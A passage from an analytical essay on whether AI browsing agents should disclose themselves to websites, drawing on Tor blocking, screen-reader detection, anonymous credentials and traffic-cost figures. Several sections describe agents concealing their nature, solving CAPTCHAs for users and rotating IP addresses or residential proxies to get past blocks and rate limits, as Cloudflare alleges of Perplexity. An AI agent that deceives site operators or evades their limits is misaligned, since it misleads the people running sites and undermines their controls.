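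The Tor Project's *The Trouble with CloudFlare* called the 94% figure unlikely. The Tor Project suspected that Cloudflare counted all traffic from an address as malicious if the address had ever sent spam. The Tor Project also cited a report by Akamai, a Cloudflare competitor, which found that visitors from Tor addresses were about as likely to buy something as other visitors. Cloudflare objected to the word "block" for what it did. The Tor Project answered that some users faced an endless series of CAPTCHAs, and that people who pay for internet access by the minute would give up.

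Cloudflare and the Tor Project may both have been partly right. A spam program can send more requests in an hour than thousands of readers, so most requests could be malicious even if most users are harmless. But other companies' estimates were much lower than Cloudflare's. According to Singh and colleagues, for example, Distil Networks classed 48% of Tor requests as malicious, compared with 38% of requests from elsewhere.

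Prince also said that far more of his customers had entered Tor addresses by hand to block them than to admit them, and he believed that most site owners would rather block Tor entirely. Cloudflare had just begun letting customers set a rule for Tor traffic, as they could for traffic from a country. Customers on its self-service plans could admit Tor visitors or make them solve a CAPTCHA, but they couldn't block them completely.

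### How Tor users fare now

Cloudflare later made an exception for Tor users. It announced that, under suitable conditions, people using Tor Browser 8.0 could reach its customers' sites through an address inside the Tor network without facing a CAPTCHA. Cloudflare could also limit request rates more precisely on that route. A site operator can make such an exception only for visitors she can recognise.

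But Tor users still run into trouble. In *ReporTor* (2026), a study that Lantern summarises, people used Tor Browser for everyday browsing for a month and reported problems. Of their 119 reports, 61% concerned pages they couldn't open and 18% concerned CAPTCHAs. Lantern notes that several sites returned an error in Tor Browser but loaded normally in Firefox. The percentages are shares of complaints rather than visits, so they don't show how often Tor fails. Nobody seems to have repeated the larger measurements of 2016 and 2017.

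People using more common software now face similar obstacles. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes how visitors meet block pages, CAPTCHAs or demands to register because they use a VPN (a service that hides their IP address) or a browser that resists fingerprinting. Mozilla adds that many sites can't tell an agent working for one person from an abusive bot, so they block both.

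### The defender's reading

Someone who defends undisclosed agents can accept all of this and still treat Tor as a warning. The Tor Project told site operators how to recognise its users, and many operators used that information to turn harmless people away. Perplexity can reasonably ask why it should identify its agents and expose its customers to the same treatment.

This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, that disclosure leads to worse treatment. It applies less directly to a customer whose agent works in her own browser, because she keeps her home IP address and her account. Amazon could still judge her by her order history after her agent disclosed itself, whereas a site operator knows nothing about a Tor user except that she uses Tor. An agent that visits sites without logging in, from a server it shares with other people's agents, would be in much the same position as the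 Tor user.

The history of Tor gives little support to premise 3, which says that the site operator isn't entitled to treat the user worse. Some of the blocking followed real attacks, and a site operator who can't tell the nurse from a spammer has an understandable reason to give her a CAPTCHA. Blocking her permanently because of something a stranger did months ago is harder to defend. The most useful response would be to let her show that she isn't the spammer without revealing who she is.

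### Signing a token without seeing it

Prince's post outlined such a response. Some of his colleagues had proposed that Tor Browser pass a test on the user's computer and then give each site an anonymous token as proof. Privacy Pass, which Mozilla dates to 2018, used a similar idea to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. An issuer, such as a CAPTCHA provider, signs tokens for people who pass its check, and websites accept the tokens later. An issuer that recorded each token could work with the websites to follow its holder around the web, so the issuer has to sign each token without seeing it.

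The arithmetic in one standard version also works with small numbers. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. After each multiplication, the browser, issuer and website divide by 33 and keep only the remainder.

1. The nurse solves a CAPTCHA. Her browser picks a random token, 19, and a random blinding number, 2. It cubes the blinding number to get 8, multiplies the token by 8 to get 152, and sends the issuer the remainder, which is 20.
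2. The issuer signs by raising 20 to the power of its secret number, 7. The remainder is 26, which it sends back.
3. The browser divides 26 by the blinding number and gets 13. This is a valid signature on the original token.
4. Days later, another website asks for proof that the nurse has passed a check. Her browser gives it the token, 19, and the signature, 13. The website cubes 13 to get 2,197, and the remainder is 19, which matches the token. It accepts the token and records it as spent.

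The issuer saw only 20 and 26, and the website saw only 19 and 13. A different token with a different blinding number would also have become 20, so the issuer and the website can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which stops anyone from working out the issuer's secret.

A token shows that its holder passed a check. Each token works only once, so the issuer can limit how often the holder uses them. But issued tokens are hard to withdraw. According to Mozilla, an issuer must either cancel everyone's tokens or risk exposing users to attacks on their privacy. A website also can't easily give a holder more access after good behavior. Newer proposals are meant to fix these problems, partly with AI agents in mind.

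### Anonymous credentials for agents

In October 2025, Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* proposed using this kind of cryptography to limit the request rates of AI agents without tracking their users. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), the proposal before the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, is the most detailed design for agents that declare themselves. It covers bots in general and doesn't single out agentic browsers. Rescorla is the engineer who defends Comet on Educated Guesswork.

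Suppose a small company makes an agent that compares train fares. The company first registers the agent with an attester, an organisation that vouches for bots meeting its published conditions, such as belonging to a registered company or paying $100. The attester gives the agent a signed statement. When the agent first visits a railway's website, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid statement from that attester, without revealing which statement. The website can also check that the agent hasn't already used its statement there in the current period, say that week, so the agent can't keep coming back as a new visitor.

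The website then issues the agent a rate-limited credential, good for perhaps 100 requests. The agent attaches a fresh proof to every request, and the website can't link these proofs to each other until the agent exceeds its limit. The design has two stages because a general zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computing. The agent makes one per site, then uses the credential, which takes less computing, for each page.

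A railway that accepts the credential can cap the visitor's requests and, if the attester vouches only for bots, knows that the visitor is a bot. The credential doesn't name the agent or its user, although an IP address or browser fingerprint might still identify them. By contrast, ChatGPT Agent's signed requests point to OpenAI's key.

This anonymity restricts what site operators can do. Rescorla and Barnes say their system can't support lists of individually approved or banned bots, or let a site audit what a particular bot has done. Two agents could also pool their credentials to exceed the limit. The draft hasn't had much security analysis, and the April version expires on 10 October 2026.

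The site would learn even less under Mozilla's proposal, PACT. It relies on things that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as paid subscriptions or verified phone numbers. A VPN company, for example, could vouch for a subscriber. Her browser would exchange this endorsement for a credential containing a hidden counter, which a website could raise when she behaves well and lower when she doesn't, without reading its value. The website should learn only whether she is within its limit, not which company vouched for her.

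Under PACT, an agent could carry its user's credential and count against the user's limit, so the user would remain accountable for it. The credential wouldn't show whether the user or the agent was clicking. PACT is therefore partly an alternative to disclosure. It would suit the volunteer who pays for her bird-watching forum's traffic, since she cares about how many pages someone loads, but it wouldn't help an advertiser who wants to pay only for views by people. Mozilla also suggests that agent operators could vouch for their own agents, and each site would decide whether to accept their endorsements.

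Cloudflare makes a similar distinction in a 2026 post, which treats as separate problems crawlers whose operators want to identify them and new clients that don't behave like browsers. It offers signed requests for the crawlers and associates the new clients with private rate limits. On that view, an agent visiting for one person might not need to identify itself. But Cloudflare's new default for pages with ads blocks agents as a category.

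### Issuers as gatekeepers

All these systems depend on somebody to vouch for visitors, and whoever does so has power over who gets in. Google's Web Environment Integrity, a proposal it abandoned in 2023, would have had a device certify to websites which browser, operating system and hardware a person was using. Mozilla argues that the certifiers would have chosen which devices and systems to approve, and that websites could then have admitted only browsers on a list. A new browser, an independent agent or a screen reader that needed a modified browser would have had almost no chance of getting onto such a list.

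A system can protect privacy and still shut people out. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, are built on Privacy Pass, and websites can't use them to link a person's visits. But only devices under the manufacturer's control can get the tokens. Mozilla warns that if many sites demanded them, people would need expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web.

*Moving past bots vs. humans* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) quotes a test Cloudflare has proposed for such schemes. Anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. If a scheme can't guarantee this, "we should stop". The test is good, but Cloudflare has a stake in the result because it would probably be among the companies checking the credentials. Khattak and colleagues saw how much depends on Cloudflare in their records from 2014 and 2015,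 when its sites suddenly blocked Tor less while other blocking of Tor stayed the same.

Mozilla wants to avoid gatekeepers by letting any website vouch for its users and letting each site choose which vouching organisations to trust. It admits that this may not be enough. A site can't see who vouched for a particular visitor, so it can't easily tell which organisation is vouching for spammers, and cautious operators may trust only a few well-known ones. Mozilla suggests using encrypted reports to score each organisation, so that sites could compare them without identifying anyone.

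Rescorla and Barnes consider the same problem from the bot developer's side. A developer would like to register once or twice and get into most sites, which is easiest if there are only a few attesters. They compare these attesters to certificate authorities, a small number of organisations that vouch for millions of websites. But a student who writes an agent at home may not have a company or a spare $100. Mozilla would let people without an endorsement fall back on CAPTCHAs or logging in, so they would be no worse off than today as long as sites keep offering those options.

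These are good reasons to be careful about who issues credentials and to reject any system that certifies a visitor's software, but they aren't reasons against disclosing that an agent is acting, because disclosure needs no issuer.

### Sites that refuse every agent

Anonymous credentials can't force a site operator to admit an agent. Rescorla and Barnes intend their design to stop sites from singling out individual bots, but a site could still refuse everyone an attester vouches for, or show bots different pages than it shows people. Better cryptography won't get Comet onto Amazon's site if Amazon wants to exclude every agent except its own.

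Agents therefore need to conceal themselves for some purposes but not for others. An agent can protect its user's identity without hiding that it is an agent, and it can stop a shop from singling out Perplexity by leaving out the company's name. Adding "AI agent" to its User-Agent string would need no new standard. A site operator couldn't verify the label, but few programs have a reason to pose as agents while agents are treated worse than people. Proving that the agent keeps to a rate limit is harder. Until systems like PACT exist, an agent operator that wants a site to trust its good conduct will usually have to identify itself.

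An AI agent needs to conceal itself only to get into sites that would refuse any agent, however private or well behaved. To justify concealment there, Perplexity would have to show that those sites have no right to refuse, and it can't cite Tor as a precedent for that. When websites turned Tor's users away, the Tor Project publicly disputed their reasons and kept publishing the addresses of its exit relays.

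## Screen readers and the right not to reveal a disability

When a blind man opens a product page for a kettle, his browser downloads the same files and builds the same model of the page as anyone else's. From that model it makes a simpler one called the accessibility tree, which identifies the page's contents by type, such as a heading that reads "Customer reviews", an image described as "red kettle, side view", or a button named "Add to basket". His screen reader, a separate program, gets these entries from the browser through the operating system and speaks them aloud or sends them to a braille display. He can press a key to jump between headings. When he activates the button, the browser normally sends the shop the same request as it would for a mouse click.

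The tree is only as good as the page's code, so if the designer didn't label the button, the man may hear only "button". According to Intopia's *Assistive Technology Survey Results 2025 Fact Sheet* (2026), 98% of the screen reader users who responded run into accessibility barriers online.

The screen reader runs on the man's own computer, so the usual defence of ad blocking, that people control their own screens, covers it too. He also chooses the kettle himself. But people who use screen readers have a further reason not to disclose them, which doesn't apply to ad blockers: disclosure could reveal a disability.

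### Why websites can't ask about screen readers

Websites have no standard way to detect a screen reader. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers* explains that screen readers don't send a User-Agent string, so site operators' analytics tools can't count them.

Phone apps can detect screen readers, but websites can't. Léonie Watson, a blind accessibility specialist, pointed out this difference on a W3C mailing list in 2018 and called the idea of extending detection to websites extremely controversial. Roselli's *On Screen Reader Detection* (2014, since updated) reproduces a complaint that in 2020 Facebook detected blind people's screen readers and hid its new avatar maker from those users.

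W3C's design principles tell engineers not to give websites a way to detect assistive technology without the user's consent. W3C argues that a site could use this information to deny or restrict the user's access, and that the information could reach people who wish the user harm, including governments. The principle applies even to features meant to help people who use assistive technology. For example, a proposal called the Accessibility Object Model included signals that a page would receive only if the visitor was using assistive technology. Its designers replaced them with signals that don't reveal this.

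The principles are guidance from W3C's technical advisers. W3C and its members have not formally endorsed them, and browser makers don't always follow such advice. In March 2019 Apple added an iPhone setting that let websites adapt to its screen reader, VoiceOver. The setting was on by default, and Apple warned that it might reveal that someone was using VoiceOver. In *How does everyone feel about Apple's new accessibility feature* (Ipadman, 2019), a VoiceOver user objected that on the internet he could take part in most places "as an equal with everyone else". In CSS-Tricks' *There isn't some way to know when—…?*, a web developer regretted that he could no longer tell clients who wanted to detect screen readers that it was technically impossible.

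### Surveys of screen reader users

Many screen reader users say they wouldn't mind websites detecting their screen readers. WebAIM, an organisation that promotes web accessibility, surveyed 1,465 people in January 2014 for its *Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results* (2014). It found that 78.4% were very or somewhat comfortable with detection, rising to 86.5% if detection made the site more accessible. Among respondents who used a screen reader because of a disability, 55.4% were very comfortable with detection, compared with 31.4% of the others.

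Marco Zehe, a blind engineer then at Mozilla, found these results shocking. In *why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing*, Zehe (2014) argued that most respondents hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. A white cane or guide dog makes its owner's blindness obvious offline, but blind people can go largely unnoticed online, which gives others a chance to treat them as equals. PowerMapper's *Detecting screen readers in analytics* quotes Watson making a similar point: "What is really being discussed is disability detection".

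Zehe and Watson also feared that site operators would use detection to send blind people to inferior versions of their sites. Many sites had offered text-only versions in the 1990s, and these tended to fall out of date. Zehe's example from 2014 was Audible, whose accessible version had fewer features and kept sending people back to the main site. Roselli added that anyone who shared a link to such a version would reveal a disability to the recipient. He also worried that if a site worked badly with screen readers, few people who needed them would stay, and the operator might then cite the low numbers as a reason not to fix it.

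Zehe argued that respondents had misunderstood the question, noting that almost 30% of them seldom or never used text-only versions when these were available. But 41% used them often or whenever they could, so the survey doesn't support his argument very well. A defender of the question on WebAIM's mailing list conceded that it hadn't described how sites might use the information, but thought the question straightforward and the results clear. Respondents said they would accept detection in return for better access, and the disagreement is partly about whether sites would provide that access, which Zehe doubted.

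A few people looked for a compromise. Roselli describes a proposal by Dylan Barrell, who works in accessibility, to have each site ask users for permission to detect a screen reader, or to limit detection to organisations that had signed a code of conduct. The National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission* discusses a similar permission for apps. Such a permission could help developers learn which screen readers their customers use, but it could also let a lazy website owner send every blind visitor to a page telling them to phone instead.

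WebAIM later repeated both questions and found people less comfortable with detection. In its *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* (2019), 62.5% were comfortable with it, and 72.9% were if it improved their access. The new wording reminded people that website owners would have the information, which may explain part of the drop. The sample also included more people without disabilities, who were again less comfortable, but this difference in the sample can account for less than half of the drop. Apple's new setting had caused an argument a few months earlier. WebAIM's published results for 2024 and 2026 don't include the question, and none of its samples was designed to represent all screen reader users.

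Even the 2014 figures wouldn't justify automatic detection, because it would also expose the people who objected. By 2019, objectors made up about a third of respondents. W3C's consent rule lets each person decide whether to be detected.

### A protected trait and a duty of equal access

Someone who learns that a visitor uses a screen reader can be fairly sure the visitor is disabled. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 94.8% of respondents used one because of a disability. Some people who build websites are wary of holding this information. Thompson (2017) told WebAIM's mailing list that her organisation couldn't legally "out" someone with a disability and that its lawyers would object to automatic detection.

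Disability law also limits what a site operator may do with the information. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled customers and requires them to make reasonable changes to their policies, unless the changes would fundamentally alter what they offer. American courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops, banks and some other businesses serving consumers in the EU to make their services accessible, although very small service businesses are exempt. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits governments to promoting disabled people's access to the internet and protecting their privacy. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

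Premise 3 of the argument for undisclosed agents, that the site operator isn't entitled to treat the user worse, is therefore much easier to defend for screen readers than for software in general. A shop that these laws cover can't turn the blind man away because he uses a screen reader. It also has no right to know that he uses one, and it doesn't need to know in order to serve him. If the shop labels its buttons properly for everyone, his screen reader can announce them.

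A sighted customer who could easily use the same page may still prefer to send an agent. Telling the shop about the agent reveals something about her shopping habits, but no disability. The shop also has no general duty to let her buy a kettle by whatever method she likes best. She may have other reasons not to mention the agent, but the blind man's reasons don't apply to her.

### The brief's warning about screen readers

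EFF, Mozilla and their co-signatories mention screen readers in their brief as part of an argument about who is liable under anti-hacking law. In 2020, Facebook threatened legal action against the developers of Friendly Social Browser, which lets people change how Facebook looks. The signatories argue that Amazon's position would put the developers of almost any tool for browsing or altering a website at similar risk. They therefore warn that sites could forbid password managers and screen readers.

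Like the ACLU's argument, this is an objection to a use of anti-hacking law rather than a defence of concealment. If a site operator could sue a screen reader's developer for helping people visit against her wishes, having the screen reader announce itself on every page would only make the developer easier to identify.

Disability law also treats the brief's two examples differently. It limits a site operator's power to forbid screen readers, whatever anti-hacking law allows, but it doesn't normally protect someone who uses a password manager just to save time. For some disabled people, though, such tools are more than a convenience. Intopia's *Assistive Technology Survey 2025* covered 218 people in Australia and New Zealand, nine in ten of them disabled. Among those who answered its question about adapting their computers, 56% often used autofill for forms or passwords.

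### Agents as assistive technology

AI agents can also be a convenience for one person and a necessity for another. Perplexity's side compares its agent to a personal shopper. In a post listed among TetraLogical's *Assistive Technology posts*, Watson writes that a personal shopping assistant is about the only way a blind person can shop for clothes independently in a department store, but few stores provide one.

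Many disabled people already use AI to get things done online. In WebAIM's 2026 survey of 1,780 people, 60.1% commonly used it to describe images, 40.6% for guidance with an online task, and 37.1% to summarise pages or documents. Only 8.2% selected none of the uses listed. Intopia found that 59% of its respondents used AI tools to help with online tasks. Most of them used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Siri, and fewer than 15% used AI features built into their assistive technology. Of the people who didn't use AI, 58% preferred other solutions and 41% had privacy or security concerns. These figures include people who only ask a chatbot for advice, so they don't measure how many let an agent click and buy for them.

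*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines AI agents that operate websites for blind and low-vision users. It describes a participant who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning that others had different flavours or better ratings. The researchers built an agent, also called Morae, that pauses at such points and asks the user to choose. In tests on real websites, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with it than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and ended up with products closer to what they wanted. An agent like this is closer to a screen reader than Comet is when it chooses batteries on its own, because users make the decisions that matter to them. But it still clicks and fills in forms, which screen reader users do themselves.

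An agent can also help with pages that a screen reader can't make usable. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome feature of the web by a clear margin. If a blind man can't solve a picture puzzle, the site shuts out a human customer. If his agent solves it for him, the agent misleads the site operator about who solved the puzzle, but not about whether a person wants to buy something. A test he could pass himself would be better and would remove his need to mislead anyone.

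### Would a disclosure rule expose disabled people?

Suppose a shop requires AI agents to identify themselves, and 100 of its 10,000 customers are blind. Forty of the blind customers and 990 of the other 9,900 shop with agents. Of the 1,030 customers labelled "AI agent", about 4% are blind, compared with 1% of all customers. The label is therefore some evidence of blindness, but a shop that assumed every labelled customer was blind would be wrong about 96% of the time.

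The label "AI agent" does not reveal that a customer is blind, because so many other people use agents that send it. Detecting a screen reader usually does reveal a disability, since nearly everyone who depends on one is disabled. An agent made for blind people would also reveal its user's disability if it sent its own name, so it should be free to call itself just "AI agent".

W3C's rule on private browsing provides the best argument for letting everyone use agents without disclosing it. Browsers offer a private mode that leaves no record on the user's device. Some people use it to stay safe from a partner, parent or employer, so W3C says websites shouldn't be able to detect anyone's use of it. It doesn't ask users to prove they are in danger. By the same reasoning, people who merely prefer agents could leave their use undisclosed so that those who need them don't stand out.

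But a disabled person's disability is hidden about as well when everyone discloses their agents as when no one does. It is exposed mainly if the site treats him as a special case. A requirement to disclose agents therefore does him little harm if the site admits them. If the site turns them away, it harms him because he must go without, hide his agent, or explain why he needs it.

American rules on guide dogs show how an exemption might work. A shop that bans dogs must normally admit a blind customer's guide dog. If the dog's purpose isn't obvious, the staff may ask whether the customer needs it because of a disability and what it has been trained to do. They may not ask about the disability itself or demand documents, but they can remove a dog that is out of control. The rules don't entitle other customers to bring in pets, openly or secretly.

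A website could similarly ban agents but let people say that they need one because of a disability, without asking for proof. Some people would lie, as some pet owners do, and those who used the exemption honestly would have to tell the site that they are disabled. An anonymous credential could hide the man's name but not the reason for his exemption. The site couldn't simply admit a list of approved assistive products either, since most of the AI users Intopia surveyed rely on the same general-purpose tools as everyone else. Many people also wouldn't ask for an exemption. About two thirds of WebAIM's respondents in 2024 rarely or never contacted website owners about the barriers they met.

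If sites admitted all well-behaved agents that identify themselves, disabled people wouldn't have to explain anything. The blind man has a good case for hiding his agent if a site bans agents anyway, he can't use its pages by other means, and the operator offers no workable exception. The site may well owe him access by law. This justifies an exemption for people in his position, but not a right for every Comet user to conceal an agent.

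Widespread concealment could even make things worse for him. Site operators who can't recognise agents by name may add more CAPTCHAs, or look for visitors who don't move a pointer as most people do. Many blind people navigate by keyboard, so these checks might block them even if they have never used an agent.

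## How the number of requests changes the comparison

People who use an ad blocker, Tor or a screen reader still open each page themselves. Someone comparing kettles may get bored and buy one after a dozen pages, but an agent can open hundreds while she does something else, and repeat the search the next day. A site operator who doesn't mind undisclosed screen readers may therefore still have a reason to mind undisclosed agents.

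The strength of that reason depends on how many requests an agent makes per task and how many tasks each user gives it. People often confuse both numbers with the share of web traffic that comes from programs of every kind, which gets the press coverage but is the least informative of the three about agents.

### Bots, crawlers and agents in the traffic figures

In June 2026 Matthew Prince of Cloudflare announced that bots had overtaken people on the web. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) gives the split as 57.4% to 42.6%. The 57.4% covers all bots, though the article attributes it to AI agents. HWSW's *Cloudflare* points out that bots also include search crawlers, collectors of training data, monitoring services and malicious programs.

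The figure also counts only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. A person's browser also requests images and scripts, which many simple bots skip, so this probably exaggerates the bots' share. In early 2026, bots made over half the requests for HTML pages but accounted for only 30.5% of all web traffic, according to *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* (Weiss, 2026), a report on Cloudflare's data published outside the company's own website.

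AI programs make up a small part of this, averaging 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. Most of those requests probably weren't made on a user's behalf. *コンテンツ独立記念日から1年* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), on Cloudflare's blog, sorts crawler requests by purpose. In June 2026, 52% were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that combine training with search or agent use made more than 36%, which leaves less than 12% for everything else.

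Traffic from AI agents is growing fast from a low base. Rzeczpospolita's *Maszyny zdominowały internet. Agentowa rewolucja AI zaśmieca sieć* reports Cloudflare's claim that agent traffic rose by more than 1,700% in a year. If agents had made 0.1% of requests before, that rise would bring them to about 1.8%. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* reports that Fastly, which also delivers websites' pages, measured a much slower rise for AI bots of all kinds, about 30% between January and May 2026.

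Cloudflare benefits when site owners worry about bots, because it sells them tools to identify, block and charge bots, as it advertises in its post *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, benefits too. But in its 2025 data, which *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises, the company found that agents and agentic browsers generated only a tiny percentage of all traffic. This finding is more believable because it doesn't help the company's sales.

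All these counts may miss agents that hide what they are. When an agent works in its user's own browser, Cloudflare may well count its requests as the user's. The counts can also mislead when a program uses a false name. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, reports that the largest "AI crawler" on his site was really a program searching for login details under a nonprofit's name.

### Requests per task and tasks per user

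Nobody seems to have published a measured count of the pages an agent opens for a typical task. InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026), which covers an interview with Prince, says a person might visit five websites before buying something and an AI service 5,000. These round numbers are illustrative, and 5,000 seems very high for a small purchase.

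Figures for tasks per user are no better. The closest is an estimate by PitchBook, a financial data company, that AI agents now do about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that could plausibly go to them, or about $200 billion. Fortune (2026) reports it alongside an estimate from the startup Forsy that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year. The two don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that both are rough. PitchBook's analyst thinks unsolved problems with payments and liability are holding agents back, so people may delegate much more once someone solves them.

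### Why some pages cost more to serve

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published better evidence about the load from automated visitors. It has some financial interest in the question because it sells access to heavy users, though it doesn't charge for its ordinary pages. The bandwidth it needs for images and videos has grown by 50% since January 2024, and in a post reprinted by The Signpost (2025), it blames programs that collect pictures for AI models. It adds that this leaves less spare capacity for when a news event draws many readers to the same article.

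*Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 paper by Wikimedia product managers Petrillo and Müller, reports that bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, and most readers get one of these copies. Crawlers open everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, and requests for those pages are more likely to go to a main data centre. The percentages imply that a bot's page view causes roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's, although some bot traffic doesn't involve page views.

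An agent may resemble a human reader or a crawler, depending on the task. It opens a popular article when someone asks about the new pope, but it opens obscure pages, much as a crawler does, when asked to check every battery a shop sells. Pages personalised to a logged-in customer cost the shop more to serve, whether a person or an agent opens them, because the shop can rarely use stored copies.

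### A worked example

Suppose a person comparing prices opens 15 pages and sees advertisements on all of them, while an agent doing the same job opens 200 and loads no advertisements. Serving 1,000 pages costs the site 10 cents, and advertisers pay it $10 for every 1,000 pages people view. These numbers are invented for illustration. If each user has one task, the results are as follows.

| Users | Cost with people | Ad income with people | Cost with agents | Ad income with agents |
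|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 cents | 15 cents | 2 cents | 0 |
| 1,000 | $1.50 | $150 | $20 | 0 |
| 100,000 | $150 | $15,000 | $2,000 | 0 |

With 100,000 users, the site makes $14,850 if they browse by hand and loses $2,000 if they all send agents. Of that $16,850 difference, $15,000 is lost advertising income and $1,850 is the cost of serving the extra pages. Limiting the agents to 15 pages each would barely help. Serving a page would have to cost about eight times as much before the extra pages cost the site as much as the lost advertising.

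So the result depends on the assumption about advertising, which doesn't fit every site. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so its whole difference is the cost of serving pages. A shop also earns money from sales. If it makes $2 on a kettle, one sale pays for the pages of 100 agents. If a customer would never have visited without her agent, the site has lost 2 cents rather than nearly 17.

If an undisclosed agent loads the advertisements, the site could bill advertisers for 200 views and earn $2 from the visit. The advertisers then bear the loss, and the site operator has less reason to look for the agent.

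The harm to a site doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of requests, either. If all 100,000 users sent their agents within the same hour, the site would receive about 5,600 page requests a second, compared with about 420 if they browsed it themselves. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second would fail under the agents' traffic, and everyone else would lose access too.

### What publishers say they lose

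News/Media Alliance (2026), the publishers' association, told the appeals court in Amazon's case that disguised bots add to bandwidth costs, often degrade service, and force site owners to take extraordinary measures to stop them. Disguised bots also make counts of clicks and views unreliable, and advertisers want proof that they are reaching people. Publishers depend on registration pages to learn about their readers and turn some into subscribers, which doesn't work if the reader is a program.

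The association's claim about bandwidth is plausible for programs that copy articles in bulk, the example the association gives, but it provides no figure for the cost. Its legal argument also doesn't cover all the harms it lists. The association accepts that visiting only the public part of Amazon's site wouldn't in itself break the anti-hacking law, but agents can use bandwidth and distort advertising counts on public pages too.

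The claim about measurement is stronger. PPC Land reports that a study for an advertisers' association estimated invalid traffic at 8.5% across all media, costing $63 billion a year. AI is a small part of this so far. DoubleVerify, which sells checks on advertising traffic, linked only 16% of the ad views by known bots in 2024 to AI scrapers. Views by known bots can also be removed from the count, which is harder to do for an agent that looks like its user.

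Hidden bots made a decline in Wikipedia's human traffic look like growth in 2025. The site seemed to have many more visitors in May and June, a large part of them from Brazil. After improving its detection, the Wikimedia Foundation attributed much of the increase to bots designed to pass as people, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. In the revised figures for March to August, human page views were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The bots were probably not shopping agents, since heise online says that such bots often copy articles in bulk.

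A subscriber who sends her agent to read the paper has still paid for it. Digital Content Next, the other publishers' group in the case, fears that an agent with one subscriber's login could copy everything she can read, and that its operator could pass summaries to people who haven't paid. That harm depends on what the operator does with the pages, and it could do the same with a declared agent. Publishers are also losing readers for reasons unrelated to hidden agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that human traffic fell by 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories, as people increasingly get their answers from AI systems.

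### If everyone did it

A publisher can concede that serving one agent's 200 pages costs almost nothing and still argue that nobody is entitled to a practice that would ruin the site if everyone adopted it. The same reasoning applies to a short cut across a lawn. One person who takes it leaves no mark, but a thousand people wear a path, and if none of them has a better claim to it than the others, it seems fair that none of them should take it.

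This kind of argument can rule out harmless acts unless it is used carefully. If everyone in town went to the same dentist on Tuesday morning, most of them would go untreated, yet a patient with an appointment on Tuesday does nothing wrong. The argument is convincing when many people are actually doing the thing, or when one person benefits because the others hold back. Agents don't seem common enough yet for an individual user to deserve much blame. But an agent's operator makes choices for all its users. When Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself, it decides for every customer at once, so it can't defend the decision by pointing to one harmless visit.

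Ad blocking is a good test of the argument because it is already widespread. In the worked example, a reader with an ad blocker costs the site 15 cents in lost income, and an agent costs it nearly 17 cents. Anyone who condemns agents because the lost advertising adds up should condemn ad blockers almost as strongly. Few people do, and the German judges who ruled for Eyeo in 2018 allowed ad blocking even after considering its effect on the whole industry.

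But those judges also counted on publishers being able to respond, which is harder with agents they can't recognise. Prince, for instance, suggests keeping the web free for people and charging bots, but a site operator can't do that if the bots look like people.

Disclosure wouldn't make an agent open fewer pages or look at advertisements. The publishers' best argument is therefore that if every agent hid, site operators would have to apply every fee and limit to human readers too, and advertisers would trust traffic counts less. Publishers can often detect ad blocking, so it isn't a counterexample, but the same complaint applies to ad blockers that evade detection.

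### Limiting requests instead of asking for identity

Defenders of undisclosed agents can reply that a site operator worried about load should limit requests. The server can count the requests from each account, cookie or IP address, and slow down or refuse any visitor who makes too many. If a shop allows each account 60 pages every ten minutes, hardly any human customer will notice, but an agent fetching 200 pages will need about half an hour.

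Counting requests per account works well when Comet uses a logged-in Amazon account, because Amazon doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent is clicking. Load alone therefore gives Amazon little reason to demand disclosure in this case.

Without a login, the server often has to count requests by IP address. Agents that run on a company's servers may share one, so a limit triggered by the busiest user applies to all of them, as happened to people who shared a Tor relay. Agents that use residential proxies can instead be undercounted. One of them could spread 200 pages evenly over 20 home addresses, and the server would count only ten from each. Petrillo and Müller say that some crawlers get around Wikimedia's limits, and Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of changing its crawlers' addresses to get past blocks. Anonymous credentials like those Mozilla proposes would help, because the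 limit would apply to each user instead of each address.

A rate limit still works on an agent that doesn't disclose itself, unless the agent keeps changing its IP address. But the shop can't set a separate limit for agents it can't identify, so it has to choose one that suits its fastest human customers. An agent running all day could then open 8,640 pages without exceeding the limit. A limit on each visitor also doesn't cap total traffic, since 100,000 agents could all stay within it.

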